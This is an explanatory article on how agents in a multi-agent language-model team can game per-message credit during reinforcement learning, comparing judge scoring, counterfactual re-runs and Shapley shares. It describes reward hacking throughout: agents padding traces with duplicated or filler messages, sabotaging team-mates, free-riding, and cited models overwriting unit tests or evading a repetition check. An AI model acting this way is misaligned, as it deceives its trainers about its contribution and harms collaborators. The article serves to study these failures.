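# How agents in a team can game per-message credit by duplication and sabotage

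## Why teams of agents are given credit for single messages, and why that credit is a proxy

Per-message credit is the reward that a training procedure gives to a single message from one agent in a team of language models. The agents work on one task by reading and adding to a shared record. Each has its own role, and often they are all the same model under different instructions. An evaluator grades only the team's final output, so the training procedure has to divide that grade among all the messages that led to it. Many ways of dividing it let an agent game the credit, which means raising its own share without helping the team. The agent can do this by repeating work, copying a team-mate, appearing under several names, or sabotaging the others.

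Yang, Mallick and colleagues (2025) claim in *Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?*, a theoretical framework from Argonne National Laboratory, that their way of dividing the grade makes two of these tricks pointless. They argue that duplicating a team-mate's work earns close to nothing and that sabotage shrinks the total to be divided. They ran no experiments, and whether the claim holds depends on details of how a team works and is trained. Their own example, a small data-analysis team, illustrates those details well.

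### From a task to a weight update

The team has three agents. A Planner proposes the steps of an analysis, a Database agent writes queries in SQL (the standard language for querying databases), and an Analyst interprets the results. Suppose a user asks for the median delivery time of last year's orders. The Planner proposes dropping cancelled orders and taking the median of the rest. The Database agent writes a query, the Analyst notices that some dates are missing, the Database agent writes a better query, and the Analyst reports 4.2 days.

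Each of these outputs is a message, whether it is text, code or a tool call. The trace is the ordered record of all messages in one run. The evaluator compares the reported figure with the known answer and returns the team score. In the framework of Yang and colleagues, this score ranges from 0 to 1. An exact match might score 1 and a partially correct estimate 0.85, while a failure scores 0.

A credit rule then turns the team score into a reward $r$ for each message. Reinforcement learning compares $r$ with a baseline $b$. In GRPO, which Zhang (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces*, a survey of the field, describes as the default in most of the multi-agent papers it covers, the baseline comes from a group of attempts at the same task. In its simplest form, the change that a message $m$ causes in the weights of the agent that wrote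 it is proportional to

$$(r - b)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(m \mid h),$$

where $h$ is what the agent had read before writing and $\pi_\theta(m \mid h)$ is the probability that an agent with weights $\theta$ writes $m$ at that point. The message becomes more likely if its reward beat the baseline and less likely if it fell short. Nothing else about the message enters the update. Whether it was true makes no difference, and neither does the agent's reason for writing it.

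### What a shared score leaves out

The simplest credit rule gives every message the team's score. Suppose a team runs the median task twice. In the first run, everything works, and the Analyst also remarks that the plan looks good. The team scores 1. In the second, the Planner writes the same sound plan, but the Database agent filters on the wrong date column, so the final figure is slightly off and the team scores 0.85. With the average of 0.925 as the baseline, every message in the first run gets +0.075, including the idle remark, and every message in the second gets −0.075, including the sound plan, so the same plan becomes more likely after the first run and less likely after the second.

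A shared score can still train the right behaviour over many runs. The idle remark turns up in good and bad runs alike, so its pluses and minuses roughly cancel, while the wrong date column turns up mostly in bad runs. But the number of runs needed is a problem, and Zhang argues that the signal for any single decision gets harder to tell from noise as traces grow longer. The argument is informal, with no proof or rate, but it is hard to dismiss given how long traces can be. The company Moonshot reports up to 1,500 coordinated steps for the agent swarm of its Kimi K2.5 model. In a trace that long, one message explaining why the plan cannot work might turn a failure into a success, but under a shared score it gets the same credit as routine chatter.

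Free-riding is a different problem, and more data would not remove it. A free-rider contributes little and still receives a share of the team's reward. If a team-mate would have done the work anyway, an agent's effort makes no difference to the score, so even a shared score with all the noise averaged out gives the agent no incentive to work. *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) notes that a shared reward updates all agents as if they had contributed equally, even when one role does most of the work. A small pressure elsewhere in the training can then determine whether an agent works or free-rides. In *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) saw one agent of a two-agent team drift into leaving blanks and copying. They trace part of the drift to a term in the training formula that favours runs with fewer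 turns.

Per-message credit is supposed to fix both problems. *The Trace Is the State* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) defines a message's worth as the expected team score given that message, minus the expected score given only what the agent had read before writing it. An idle remark is then worth about zero whether the run goes well or badly.

The evidence that finer credit trains better teams is encouraging but limited. Chen and colleagues trained a two-agent team with their method, C3, and over five training seeds it scored 8.28 points higher on a set of mathematics problems than a team trained with MAGRPO, which uses the shared score. *COSAC* (2026) compared credit for each agent with a shared group reward in a team of four very small models, but used only ten science questions, which are too few to settle much. When the reward depended on the agents agreeing on the correct answer,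 the final team reward was 0.910 with credit for each agent and 0.838 with the shared reward. At the other end of the range of rewards tested, the shared reward had the higher mean, but the error bars overlapped. The approach is also new. Among the 84 entries that Zhang had collected by May 2026, only C3 explicitly estimated the value of single messages by comparing them with alternatives.

Zhang points out a drawback of finer credit, which is that each additional reward signal gives the agents one more thing to exploit. In a typical mixture of signals, only the task outcome is based on ground truth.

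### Goodhart's law in a team of three

A proxy is a measured quantity that training rewards in place of what its designers want. The classic warning about proxies comes from the economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote in 1975 that an observed statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it" for purposes of control. The popular version is that when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure (also used in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026). *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) separates four mechanisms that this version covers, all of which can occur in the data-analysis team.

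- Regressional: selecting for a high proxy also selects for the noise in it. Some of the top-scoring runs are ones in which the Analyst guessed and happened to be right.
- Extremal: strong selection reaches a region where the old relationship no longer holds. A second query often catches an error, but a Database agent that has learned to write forty queries buries the Analyst in output.
- Causal: acting on the proxy breaks its link to the goal. Careful Planners tend to write long plans, and making a careless Planner write longer ones leaves it careless.
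- Adversarial: an agent with a different goal exploits the proxy. A Database agent that earns credit for being hard to replace starts labelling its columns with codes that no other agent can read.

Much of what follows concerns a form of the adversarial variant of Goodhart's law that Manheim and Garrabrant call the cobra effect. The name comes from a supposed episode in colonial India, where the British authorities offered a reward for dead cobras and people began to breed them. In the cobra effect, the regulator attaches an incentive to a metric and leaves others to act on the metric. Training an agent on its own credit creates this kind of incentive.

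*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) set this variant aside because its models were not powerful enough to manipulate a proxy, and it warned that its results might break down once models became powerful enough. Some models now are, and *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (2026) lists trained models that overwrite unit tests, delete assertions and alter the functions that score them.

How much harm a proxy does depends on how its errors are distributed. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak form of the law, where pushing the measure further is useless for the goal, from a strong form, where it is harmful. They prove that which form holds depends on the tail of the distribution of the discrepancy between goal and measure, with long tails favouring the bad outcomes. For a judge, meaning a model that scores single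 messages, this suggests that one that is nearly always right but occasionally gives far too high a score is more worrying than one that is slightly off on every message.

Most of this describes one optimiser facing one proxy. In *Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence*, Manheim (2018) asks what changes when several agents, each with its own metric, act on the same system without coordinating. The main change is that an agent's proxy can fail because of what the others do. In one of his models, the metric tracks the goal up to a threshold, beyond which the relationship reverses. The agents can cross that threshold together even though none can cross it alone. Suppose the Analyst can reliably read 8,000 words of shared record, and each of the three agents has learned that adding 3,000 words of detail raises its credit. If two agents do this,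 there is no harm. If the third does too, the record reaches 9,000 words, the Analyst misses something, and all three lose.

Manheim calls this accidental steering and lists four other failures. Agents with compatible goals can waste effort competing for a shared resource, such as turns to speak. One agent can exploit predictable weaknesses in how another chooses. It can give a teammate false evidence or hide true evidence from it. It can also tamper directly with a teammate's reward, inputs or outputs. Manheim's definition of a multi-agent failure does not require malice.

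He uses toy models, and many of his cases come from markets and games, where the players have separate interests from the start. He also observes that systems trained together on a single goal necessarily end up cooperating. A team trained on one shared score is such a system, so its Database agent gains nothing from the Analyst's failure. Splitting the score into separate credits gives each agent its own metric, which allows the rivalry that the shared score prevented. Limiting free-riding can therefore encourage rivalry, and a good credit rule has to do the first without causing much of the second.

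### Two proxies, one on top of the other

Training relies on two proxies, and an agent can game either one. The team score stands in for what the user wants, and the credit given to a message stands in for that message's contribution to the team score.

Agents can game the team score because an evaluator reduces a complex objective to a number. Wang and colleagues point out that very different behaviours then receive the same score, so a valid proof and a fabricated one may look alike. For example, the Analyst might find the file with the expected answer and copy the figure. The team score would rise, and the credit rule would divide a score that the team did not earn. Every agent gains from this kind of cheating, which may be why it can spread. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) studies how such strategies pass from one agent to another.

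An attack on the credit looks different because it need not raise the team score. Suppose the Database agent pastes a summary of the Planner's plan above each query, and the credit rule counts the summary among the reasons for the run's success. The final answer and team score stay the same, but some of the Planner's credit moves to the Database agent. Someone watching only team scores during training would miss this. If the agent gains credit by hurting a team-mate, the team score may even fall, which looks like any other training problem.

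A defence against one attack therefore does little against the other. Even with a flawless evaluator, agents can exploit the division of the score as easily as before. Chen and colleagues call their credit exact, but they mean exact with respect to the team score, up to sampling noise, so if that score is corrupted, the credit is too.

### The kinds of gaming, and two solvers

Duplication means adding a message or an agent that repeats what is already there, as when the Analyst restates the Planner's steps in new words. Replication is duplication in which one party acts under several identities and collects the credit for all of them. For example, a Database agent might launch a second copy of itself, with both copies' rewards used to update the same weights. Sabotage means lowering a team-mate's performance or measured contribution, for example by returning rows without column names so that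 the Analyst misreads them. Free-riding means receiving a share of the credit without contributing, as the Analyst does when it only writes "agreed".

An agent can game credit without intending to, though all of these words suggest a schemer. Suppose that in one run out of twenty the Database agent happens to open with a recap of the plan, and that messages with a recap receive slightly more credit than its other messages. The update makes recaps a little more likely, so the next batch of runs contains more of them. They again receive more credit, and after enough rounds the agent recaps every time. It never has to represent the credit rule or want to beat it. A model that can reason about how it is graded may find an exploit much faster, but the weight update works the same way in both cases.

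The smallest team in which this matters has two solvers, A and B, and either can earn the full score alone.

| Who works | Team score |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0 |
| A only | 1 |
| B only | 1 |
| Both | 1 |

The case is deliberately extreme in that both solvers are perfect, so the second adds nothing to the score. If each instead succeeded only 80% of the time, independently, and the team submitted the right answer whenever either solver had it, the pair would succeed 96% of the time and the second solver would be worth having.

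An agent's marginal contribution is the team score with the agent minus the score without it. When solvers A and B both work, each has a marginal contribution of 1 − 1 = 0, although the team scores 1 and would score 0 if neither worked. If B does nothing, A's marginal contribution rises to 1 − 0 = 1, even though A does the same work and the user gets the same answer. A shared score would give A 1 in both cases. Credit based on marginal contribution therefore gives A more when B does nothing, and how much more depends on the formula.

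## How credit for a message is computed

Credit rules differ mainly in how they estimate a message's value. A judge can read the message and give an opinion, or the training procedure can change or remove something, run the team again and compare the two scores. Shapley methods make that comparison for many sub-teams and average the results.

### A judge scores each message

The method that takes the least compute is to have another model score each message. The model reads the message in its context and returns a number, which becomes the message's reward. *Scaling multiagent systems with process rewards* (Li, Ren and Yan, 2026) uses such a model, called a coach, to score every action in a multi-agent system.

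In the run about the median delivery time, a judge that scores each message from 0 to 1 might give the plan 0.9, the first query 0.4, the Analyst's remark about missing dates 0.9, the second query 0.9 and the final figure 1. Scoring these five messages takes five calls to the judge, and the team does not have to run again. The judge can also give a sound plan a high score in a run that fails later, which is impossible with a shared score.

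But these rewards are not tied to the outcome. The five scores add up to 4.1 although the team score is 1, and if the judge overrates a message, no further run is done that would expose the mistake. Some judging rules also suit a single model better than a team. Yang and colleagues give the example of OmegaPRM, a 2024 method for labelling the steps of a solution. It finds the first error, then labels every earlier step valid and every later step invalid. In a team, that rule would penalise the Database agent for its second query, even though that query repairs the first. In a run without errors, every step counts as valid, including a remark that adds nothing.

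### Comparing the team with and without an agent

Counterfactual methods replace the judge's opinion with a comparison. Let $N$ be the full team and $v(S)$ the team score when only the agents in $S$ take part. The leave-one-out credit of agent $i$ is

$$D_i = v(N) - v(N \setminus \{i\}).$$

The idea is older than language models. Wolpert and Tumer's difference rewards, from 2001, replace the agent's action with a fixed default and subtract the reward the team would then have received from the reward it did receive. The subtracted reward was always the difficult part, because the default action was never taken, and trying it in a physical environment means resetting that environment.

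COMA, which Foerster and colleagues introduced in 2018, therefore predicts the missing outcomes. It trains a critic, a model $Q$ that estimates the team's future reward from the current state $s$ and the actions $u$ of all the agents. Agent $i$ then receives

$$A_i = Q(s, u) - \sum_{u_i'} \pi_i(u_i' \mid h_i)\, Q\big(s, (u_{-i}, u_i')\big),$$

where $h_i$ is what the agent had observed, $\pi_i$ gives the probability of each action it might have taken and $u_{-i}$ is what the others did. The sum is the agent's average prospect over all its possible actions at that moment. If it has two equally likely moves, which the critic values at 10 and 4, choosing the better one earns 10 − 7 = 3.

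COMA needs a short list of possible actions, and no such list exists for a message of a hundred words, so methods for language models have to sample a few alternative messages or leave the message out.

### Removing the Thinker

*Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* does without the message. Its method, CCPO, trains a Thinker, which writes out some reasoning, and a Solver, which reads the reasoning and answers. For each problem, the pair makes several attempts together and the Solver makes the same number alone. The Thinker's raw credit for attempt $j$ is

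$$\Delta_j = R_{\text{joint}, j} - R_{\text{solo}, j}.$$

If the four joint attempts score 1, 1, 1, 0 and the four solo attempts score 0, 1, 0, 0, the Thinker's four messages get credits of 1, 0, 1, 0. The second message led to a correct answer and the fourth to a wrong one, yet they get the same credit because each joint attempt is paired with an arbitrary solo attempt. Subtracting the average solo score instead would give the second message 0.75 and the fourth −0.25. CCPO keeps the pairs, rescales the differences with running averages, maps them into the range from −1 to 1 and compares them with the other attempts at the same problem.

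The Solver needs a different rule because without the Solver there is no answer to grade. Its reward mixes the joint score and the solo score, with more weight on the joint score if the Thinker has helped in the past. The Solver is therefore trained partly to do well alone, and the better it does alone, the less credit is left for the Thinker.

The paper proves that subtracting the solo score does not bias the Thinker's training. More precisely, if the subtracted number does not depend on what the Thinker wrote, the average weight update is the same as under the shared score. This is reassuring, but it also means that the subtraction can at best remove noise. When the Solver would have succeeded anyway, an idle Thinker and a hard-working one both get 0, so the incentive to free-ride remains. (CCPO's squashing step makes the equivalence only approximate.)

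The same theorem gives some protection against gaming. As long as its condition holds, the Thinker can raise its expected credit only by raising the expected team score. The protection disappears if the Thinker can influence its comparison run, for example by leaving a misleading file where the solo Solver will read it.

On MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, CCPO beat the shared reward by a modest 1.0 to 2.2 points across four base models trained with the optimiser GRPO. On AMC23, a smaller set, CCPO's results ranged from 12.5 points worse to 15 points better. Each figure comes from a single training run, and CCPO used more computation than the shared reward, so the small differences are weak evidence that CCPO is better.

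### Replacing one message and running the rest

Removing an agent shows whether the team needed it, but not whether this message was better than another one the agent could have written. C3, the method of Chen and colleagues, answers that question directly. It goes back to the point just before a message, samples $n$ alternatives from the same agent, and lets the rest of the team finish the run $c$ times after each. If $\hat Q_j$ is the average team score after alternative $j$, its credit is

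$$\hat A_j = \hat Q_j - \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{k \neq j} \hat Q_k.$$

In the C3 training set-up, a Reasoner writes a plan and an Actor solves the problem. For each problem, C3 samples two plans and has the Actor continue each of them four times. A plan's credit is its success rate minus the other plan's. If the first plan leads to three correct answers and the second to one, the first gets 0.75 − 0.25 = +0.5 and the second gets −0.5. The same eight runs also determine the Actor's credit, which is each solution's score minus the average score of the other three solutions to the same plan. After the first plan, each correct solution gets 1 − 2/3 = +1/3 and the wrong one gets 0 − 1 = −1. This takes ten messages, while eight separate runs would take sixteen.

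Credit under C3 is relative to the agent's alternatives. If a Database agent pastes a recap above every query, all its alternatives contain the recap too, so comparing them can't show whether the recap is useful.

The method requires the trace to contain everything that affects what happens next, a condition Chen and colleagues call the trace being the state. The trace must include tool results, memory and decisions about who speaks so that the system can restore them. A random component can be left out if the re-run draws it afresh from the same distribution, which adds noise but no bias. If any other state is missing from the trace, the re-run can start from a different state than the original run did. For example, if the Database agent's first query created a temporary table, restoring the text of the conversation does not delete the table, so the alternative query runs in a database that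 already contains it, while the original query did not.

When the condition holds, C3's credit is correct on average, but it can still be noisy. Chen and colleagues measured the noise with rank correlation, which is 1 when two methods put the alternatives in the same order and 0 when their orders are unrelated. Their reference was the average of 16 fresh continuations for each alternative. C3 with four continuations had a correlation of 0.69 with this reference, close to the 0.73 between two such references. A critic trained on the same runs reached only 0.29, and training it on two or four times as many runs did not close the gap. This is good evidence against relying on this kind of critic, but weaker evidence about a strong language model used as a judge, which is a different kind of predictor.

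These results come from a two-agent team, and longer chains are much harder. Chen and colleagues split the continuations into two halves and checked whether both halves ranked the alternatives for the opening message in the same way. With four alternatives and four continuations each, the agreement was 0.64 for two agents, 0.15 for a chain of five and 0.01 for a chain of ten. The noise in one credit has variance

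$$\frac{\sigma^2 n}{c\,(n-1)},$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the team score once the message is fixed. The number of agents does not appear in this formula. What shrinks is the signal: the first agent in the chain of ten only restates the problem, so its alternatives hardly differ in value. From the reported variances, each half would need roughly a hundred continuations per alternative, rather than two, to match the agreement in the two-agent team. The ranking of such messages is close to random at any ordinary budget.

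C3's 8.28-point advantage over MAGRPO on MATH500 comes from a setting that limits each message to 512 tokens, in which C3 scored 82.8% and MAGRPO 74.5%. With a limit of 2,048 tokens, the model scored 88.5% before training and 89.5% after training with C3, while MAGRPO reached 89.0% before its training broke down. The two settings sampled answers differently, so the scores are not strictly comparable, but much of the 8.28-point advantage may come from learning to finish within 512 tokens rather than from better teamwork.

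Neither the C3 paper nor the CCPO paper tests for gaming. Both measure accuracy on mathematics problems, and the CCPO paper leaves unreliable and adversarial collaborators to future work.

### Re-runs, masking and the effect of deletion

C3 and CCPO both generate new text after the change, which makes them re-runs. Masking takes less compute because it deletes an agent's messages but keeps what the others wrote in response. Masking and re-runs can give very different credit to the same message. In the data-analysis team, the Analyst's remark about missing dates led the Database agent to write a better query. If masking deletes the remark and keeps the better query, the final figure is still right, and the remark appears worthless. In a re-run without the remark, the Database agent may never fix its query, which would lower the score.

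When the procedure re-runs the team, it must still either delete the message or replace it. Chen and colleagues prove that if a later agent sees the message word for word, deleting it shifts the distribution of what that agent reads by at least $1 - p$, where $p$ is the probability that the sender would have written an empty message anyway. Agents almost never write nothing, so the shift is close to its maximum in practice.

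The proof shows that the resulting error in the credit is at most the size of the shift times the range of expected scores that the later agent's inputs can lead to. It does not show that deletion always gives wrong credit. If the later agent would have done equally well without the message, the error is zero. More runs do not reduce a nonzero error.

The error is also the same for every message the agent might have written at that point, so deletion shifts all their credits equally and preserves their ranking. The result is compatible with CCPO's theorem because a constant offset does not change the average direction of the update. The offset becomes a problem when a procedure compares credits between agents or between points in the run, as it must when it divides a fixed score among them.

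### Shapley shares

Leave-one-out credits usually do not add up to the team score. Suppose the data-analysis team scores 1 with all three agents, 0.4 without the Planner, and 0 whenever the Database agent or the Analyst is missing. The leave-one-out credits are then 0.6 for the Planner and 1 for each of the others, a total of 2.6 for a team score of 1.

The Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953, solves this by imagining that the agents join the team one at a time. Each agent gets the increase in score at the moment it joins, averaged over all possible orders. For a team of $n$ agents, this is

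$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n!}\sum_{o} \big(v(B_o \cup \{i\}) - v(B_o)\big).$$

The sum runs over all $n!$ joining orders $o$, and $B_o$ is the set of agents that join before agent $i$ in that order. In the example, the Planner adds 0.6 if it joins last, which happens in a third of the orders, and nothing otherwise, so its share is 0.6/3 = 0.2. The Database agent adds 1 if it joins after both others (probability 1/3) and 0.4 if it joins after the Analyst but before the Planner (probability 1/6), so its share is 1/3 + 0.4/6 = 0.4. The Analyst's share is also 0.4, and the three shares add up to 1.

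The example shows two of the axioms that make the Shapley value attractive. Symmetry means that agents that contribute equally to every sub-team get equal shares, as the Database agent and the Analyst do. Efficiency means that the shares add up to the value of the full team minus that of the empty team (0 here). Under the null-player axiom, an agent that never changes the score gets nothing. Under a fourth axiom, additivity, an agent's share in the sum of two games is the sum of its shares in each. The Shapley value is the only rule that satisfies all four.

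### From a team score to message rewards

The framework of Yang and colleagues first computes $v(S)$ for the sub-teams, or coalitions. For each coalition, it replays the original trace up to the first turn of a missing agent. After that, the agents in the coalition write new messages, with the random seeds frozen, and a baseline policy takes the missing agents' turns. For example, a coalition without the Analyst keeps the plan and the first query, but one without the Planner starts from the beginning.

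Three agents form eight coalitions, including the full team and the empty one, and ten agents form 1,024. For larger teams, Yang and colleagues suggest sampling $M$ random joining orders and averaging each agent's contribution over them. They say a few hundred samples are enough in practice, though they have no data to support this. Without reusing earlier results, 200 orders for ten agents take about 2,000 evaluations, more than the exact calculation. With 200 orders, sampling saves work only for teams of twelve or more.

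To save more, they propose a small model that predicts the shares from the trace. This brings back the problem re-runs were supposed to solve, because this model can be as unreliable as the critic Chen and colleagues compared with C3.

The next step divides an agent's share among its messages. A judge labels each message +1 if it is in line with the agent's overall contribution, −1 if it works against it and 0 if it does neither. In the version of November 2025, message $t$ of agent $i$ gets

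$$r_{i,t} = s_{i,t}\,\frac{|s_{i,t}|}{S_i}\,\phi_i, \qquad S_i = \sum_u |s_{i,u}|,$$

where $s_{i,t}$ is the label and the sum runs over all the agent's messages. Yang and colleagues state that these rewards add up to $\phi_i$, but this is true only if no label is −1 and at least one is +1. If the Database agent has a share of 0.4 and the judge labels its first query −1 and its second +1, the queries get −0.2 and +0.2. They add up to 0, and the agent's 0.4 has disappeared. The same happens if the judge labels both queries 0.

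Yang and colleagues have since changed the formula. In the current version, a redundant message gets a baseline share of its agent's credit, although the discussion section still describes its reward as near zero. Some conflict of this kind is hard to avoid, because if all of an agent's messages are redundant, their rewards cannot all be near zero and still add up to the agent's credit.

The labels cause another problem when an agent's share is negative. The 2025 text defines them by the direction of the agent's actual contribution, even if it is harmful. A message that adds to the harm then gets +1, which becomes a penalty when multiplied by the negative share. But according to the discussion, the judge only has to decide whether a message fits the agent's intended role. Under that reading, suppose a Database agent with a share of −0.2 writes one query that does its job (+1) and one that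 does damage (−1). The good query gets −0.1 and the damaging one gets +0.1, so the rule trains the agent to do damage.

### Failed runs

This applies only to runs with a team score above 0. When a run fails completely, the shares have to add up to zero, and Yang and colleagues consider them too uninformative to train on. They instead use a binary search to find the first error. At each step, a judge reads the trace up to some point and decides whether the run is still on track, and the search narrows in on the message where the judge's decision changes. This takes about $\log_2 T$ calls to the judge for a trace of $T$ messages.

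Each training example then pairs the faulty message with a better one for the same context. The better message may come from a correction, a similar successful run, or a fix by a person or another model. Methods such as DPO, which trains a model to prefer one of two outputs, can use these pairs directly. Another judge reviews the messages after the error and favours those that try to repair it.

Binary search works reliably only if a run that has gone wrong stays wrong. In a trace of eight messages, an agent might make an error in message 2, repair it in message 4 and make a fatal error in message 6. The search first checks the trace up to message 4, finds it on track, and eventually picks message 6. The first error is message 2 by the framework's own definition. Message 6 is arguably the more useful answer, but the search reaches it only because its first check happened to include the repair.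 One of the framework's advertised strengths is that it allows for repairs, but this step does not.

### What counts as absence

Every Shapley share depends on the baseline policy, the stand-in for a missing agent. Suppose the Database agent always succeeds and the other two agents do their jobs. If the stand-in returns an empty table, the team scores 0 without the real agent, so the agent's contribution to the full team is 1. If the stand-in is a smaller model whose queries lead to the right answer 70% of the time, the contribution is only 0.3, even though the agent has done the same work.

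Yang and colleagues discuss this problem for teams of specialised models. A stand-in that is too weak makes specialists look too valuable, and one that is too strong hides real contributions. They suggest using a minimal output for each role (such as the empty table), a weaker model of the same type, or simple templates such as default queries. They leave the choice open, so two faithful implementations of the framework could train agents on quite different rewards.

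The choice of stand-in also affects the claim that the shares add up to the team score. They add up to $v(N) - v(\emptyset)$, where the empty team consists entirely of stand-ins. If stand-ins alone score 0.4 and the real team scores 1, the agents share only 0.6. Another option in the paper is to use a frozen reference model as the stand-in. If the agents start training as copies of that model, their expected shares are all zero at that point, even if the team works perfectly, because they are no better than their stand-ins.

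### The claim about duplication and sabotage

Yang and colleagues base their claim about gaming on the Shapley step. They write that "duplicating another agent's work yields near-zero marginal credit". They argue that sabotage lowers the value of the coalitions, and therefore the total to divide, "so it does not increase one's own share". They later list both points among the framework's theoretical guarantees.

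Both points need a derivation, but the paper gives none beyond these sentences, and it reports no experiments. A copy adds little when it joins after the original, but the Shapley value also counts the orders in which the copy joins first. By symmetry, the two agents get equal shares if they are interchangeable. A smaller total does not by itself rule out a larger share for the saboteur.

| | Judge | Counterfactual comparison | Shapley shares |
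|---|---|---|---|
| Information needed | The message and its context; a known answer is optional | A team score, and for C3 a trace that records everything that affects the rest of the run | A team score for every coalition used, a baseline policy, and a judge to divide each agent's share |
| Runs | The original run, plus one judge call per message | CCPO: one solo attempt for each joint attempt. C3: $n \times c$ continuations at each point, some of which can serve several messages | Up to $2^n$ coalitions for $n$ agents, or about $M \times n$ evaluations with $M$ sampled orders |
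| What counts as absence | Nothing, since the judge removes no message | CCPO: the Solver works without the Thinker. C3: the same agent writes a different message | The baseline policy acts in the agent's place |

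## Repeated messages and staged repairs when each message is scored separately

When a judge scores each message separately, the total credit isn't fixed, so an agent can earn more by sending more messages. Suppose the judge gives the Planner 0.9 for a sound plan, and the Planner then sends the same plan again in other words. A judge that checks only whether a message is correct gives the second version 0.9 as well. If training adds up the scores along the trace, $n$ copies of a message with score $q$ earn $nq$. Ten copies of the plan therefore earn 9, even though the last nine give the team no new information.

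Most reinforcement learning does add up scores. It credits a message with its own reward and the rewards that come after it,

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots,$$

so that a good early move gets credit for what it makes possible. The discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. With $\gamma = 0.99$, an endless series of copies is worth $100q$, which is hardly a restraint. With $\gamma = 1$, only the limit on the length of the run keeps the total from growing.

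Training can reward padding even if it compares each message's score with an average instead of summing the scores. If the Planner's messages average 0.7, a restated plan that scores 0.9 beats that average by 0.2, so the Planner becomes more likely to restate plans. Restating is also safer than proposing a new step, which might be wrong.

### Reasoning models that learned to pad

The clearest measurements come from single models that solve math problems in steps. Each step corresponds to a message in a trace, and the scoring arithmetic is the same.

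Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, trained a small open model, Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, with two rewards. A correct final answer earned 5, and each step earned at most 1 from a process reward model (a judge trained to score steps). Six useless steps scored at 0.9 each would therefore earn 5.4, more than a correct answer.

Before training, the model solved 24.9% of the problems in the MATH test set. Training on correct answers alone raised this to 30.6%. With the judge's scores added, accuracy was 11.2% after the first of five passes through the data, and it fell badly in later passes. The solutions also grew much longer and had many more steps. In one solution, the model wrote steps such as "Understand pattern" and "Establish formula", which the judge scored at 0.93 to 0.98, followed by single words and an emoji. The judge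 gave these last steps only 0.12 to 0.20, but any score above zero adds to the total, which was about 146 for the whole solution.

The judge's training labels help explain why it scored filler so highly. For each step of a sample solution, a larger model continued from that point eight times, and the step counted as correct if any of the eight continuations reached the right answer. An empty step passes this test easily because it leaves the solution as promising as before. A judge trained on such labels estimates whether the solution can still succeed, so adding up its scores counts the same good prospects again at every step.

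Gao and colleagues also took correct solutions and padded them by hand. A solution's summed score rose far above the original's when it repeated a middle step or ended in a string of steps like "Step done". A constant penalty for each step did not fix this. With a penalty of 0.1, for example, a filler step that scores 0.9 still adds 0.8 to the total. Dividing the total by the number of steps failed in another test, where the solution repeated its last sentence many times, because repeating the best-scoring step raises the average.

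Their two remedies change the scores before training adds them up. Clip subtracts a threshold $\eta$ from each score $q_k$ and removes anything positive:

$$r_k = \min(q_k - \eta,\; 0).$$

With $\eta = 0.8$, a step that scores 0.9 earns 0, and one that scores 0.3 earns −0.5. No number of good steps can bring the total above zero. Delta subtracts the next step's score from the current one:

$$r_k = q_k - q_{k+1}.$$

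The second-to-last step keeps its full score, and the last step gets none because the reward for a correct answer already covers it. The other scores cancel in the sum, so the total is always $q_1$, the first step's score, however many copies follow.

Both remedies prevented the collapse. Accuracy was 30.3% with Clip, 30.7% with Delta and 31.4% with the two combined, but training on correct answers alone reached 30.6%. Across six models of 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, the combination was at most 0.9 points better than correct answers alone, and for one model it was slightly worse. When the models sampled their answers instead of always choosing the most likely token, the gains were 0.4 to 1.8 points. These results are good evidence that the remedies prevent the collapse, but much weaker evidence that a judge is worth using when correct answers are available.

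### The minimum in place of the sum

In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) argue that summing step scores is the main cause of the problem. Their method, PURE, values a solution by its weakest step. A step's return is the lowest score from that step onwards, and steps after the weakest one get 0. Adding steps can't raise the minimum, so padding a solution doesn't increase its value.

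In practice, PURE multiplies each score $q_i$ by a weight,

$$w_i = \frac{e^{-q_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{-q_j/T}},$$

and then adds up the results as usual. The weights are largest for the lowest scores, and as the temperature $T$ approaches zero, all the weight moves to the weakest step. The experiments used $T = 0.1$.

When Cheng and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on summed scores, training collapsed at step 25. By step 80, the model's average on five mathematics benchmarks had fallen to around 30%, from 39.5% before training. This happened because the judge gave higher scores to steps that discuss how to approach a problem than to steps that try to solve it. The model learned to discuss problems without solving them, which is similar to padding.

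With the minimum, the same judge produced a model that averaged 49.3%, about the same as the 48.3% from training on checked answers. But at training step 270, the judge's scores rose and the real success rate fell sharply. The same thing happened in every experiment that relied on the judge alone. The models had begun to answer with "Thank you", "Happy Birthday" or nothing at all. Cheng and colleagues blame the judge's design, because it reads from left to right and scores each step without any information about whether more follows. Using the minimum doesn't prevent this, because a solution with no real steps has no weak step to lower its score.

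Adding checked answers for one problem in ten kept training stable and raised the average to 53.3%. The stability matters more than the higher average, because almost all of the gain comes from AMC23, a small benchmark. This model scored 82.5% on it, and the judge-only model scored 60%. On the other four benchmarks, the two models' averages are within a point of each other.

Checking answers does not rule out repetition. In another run, on a different base model, Cheng and colleagues doubled the weight of the judge's scores. At step 361, some long and highly repetitive solutions began to pass the answer check, and by step 365 training had collapsed. The researchers measured repetition by looking for matching stretches of text, and tried giving highly repetitive solutions no reward for correct answers. This did not help much, because the model learned to repeat itself in ways the measure did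 not detect.

### Too many steps or too few

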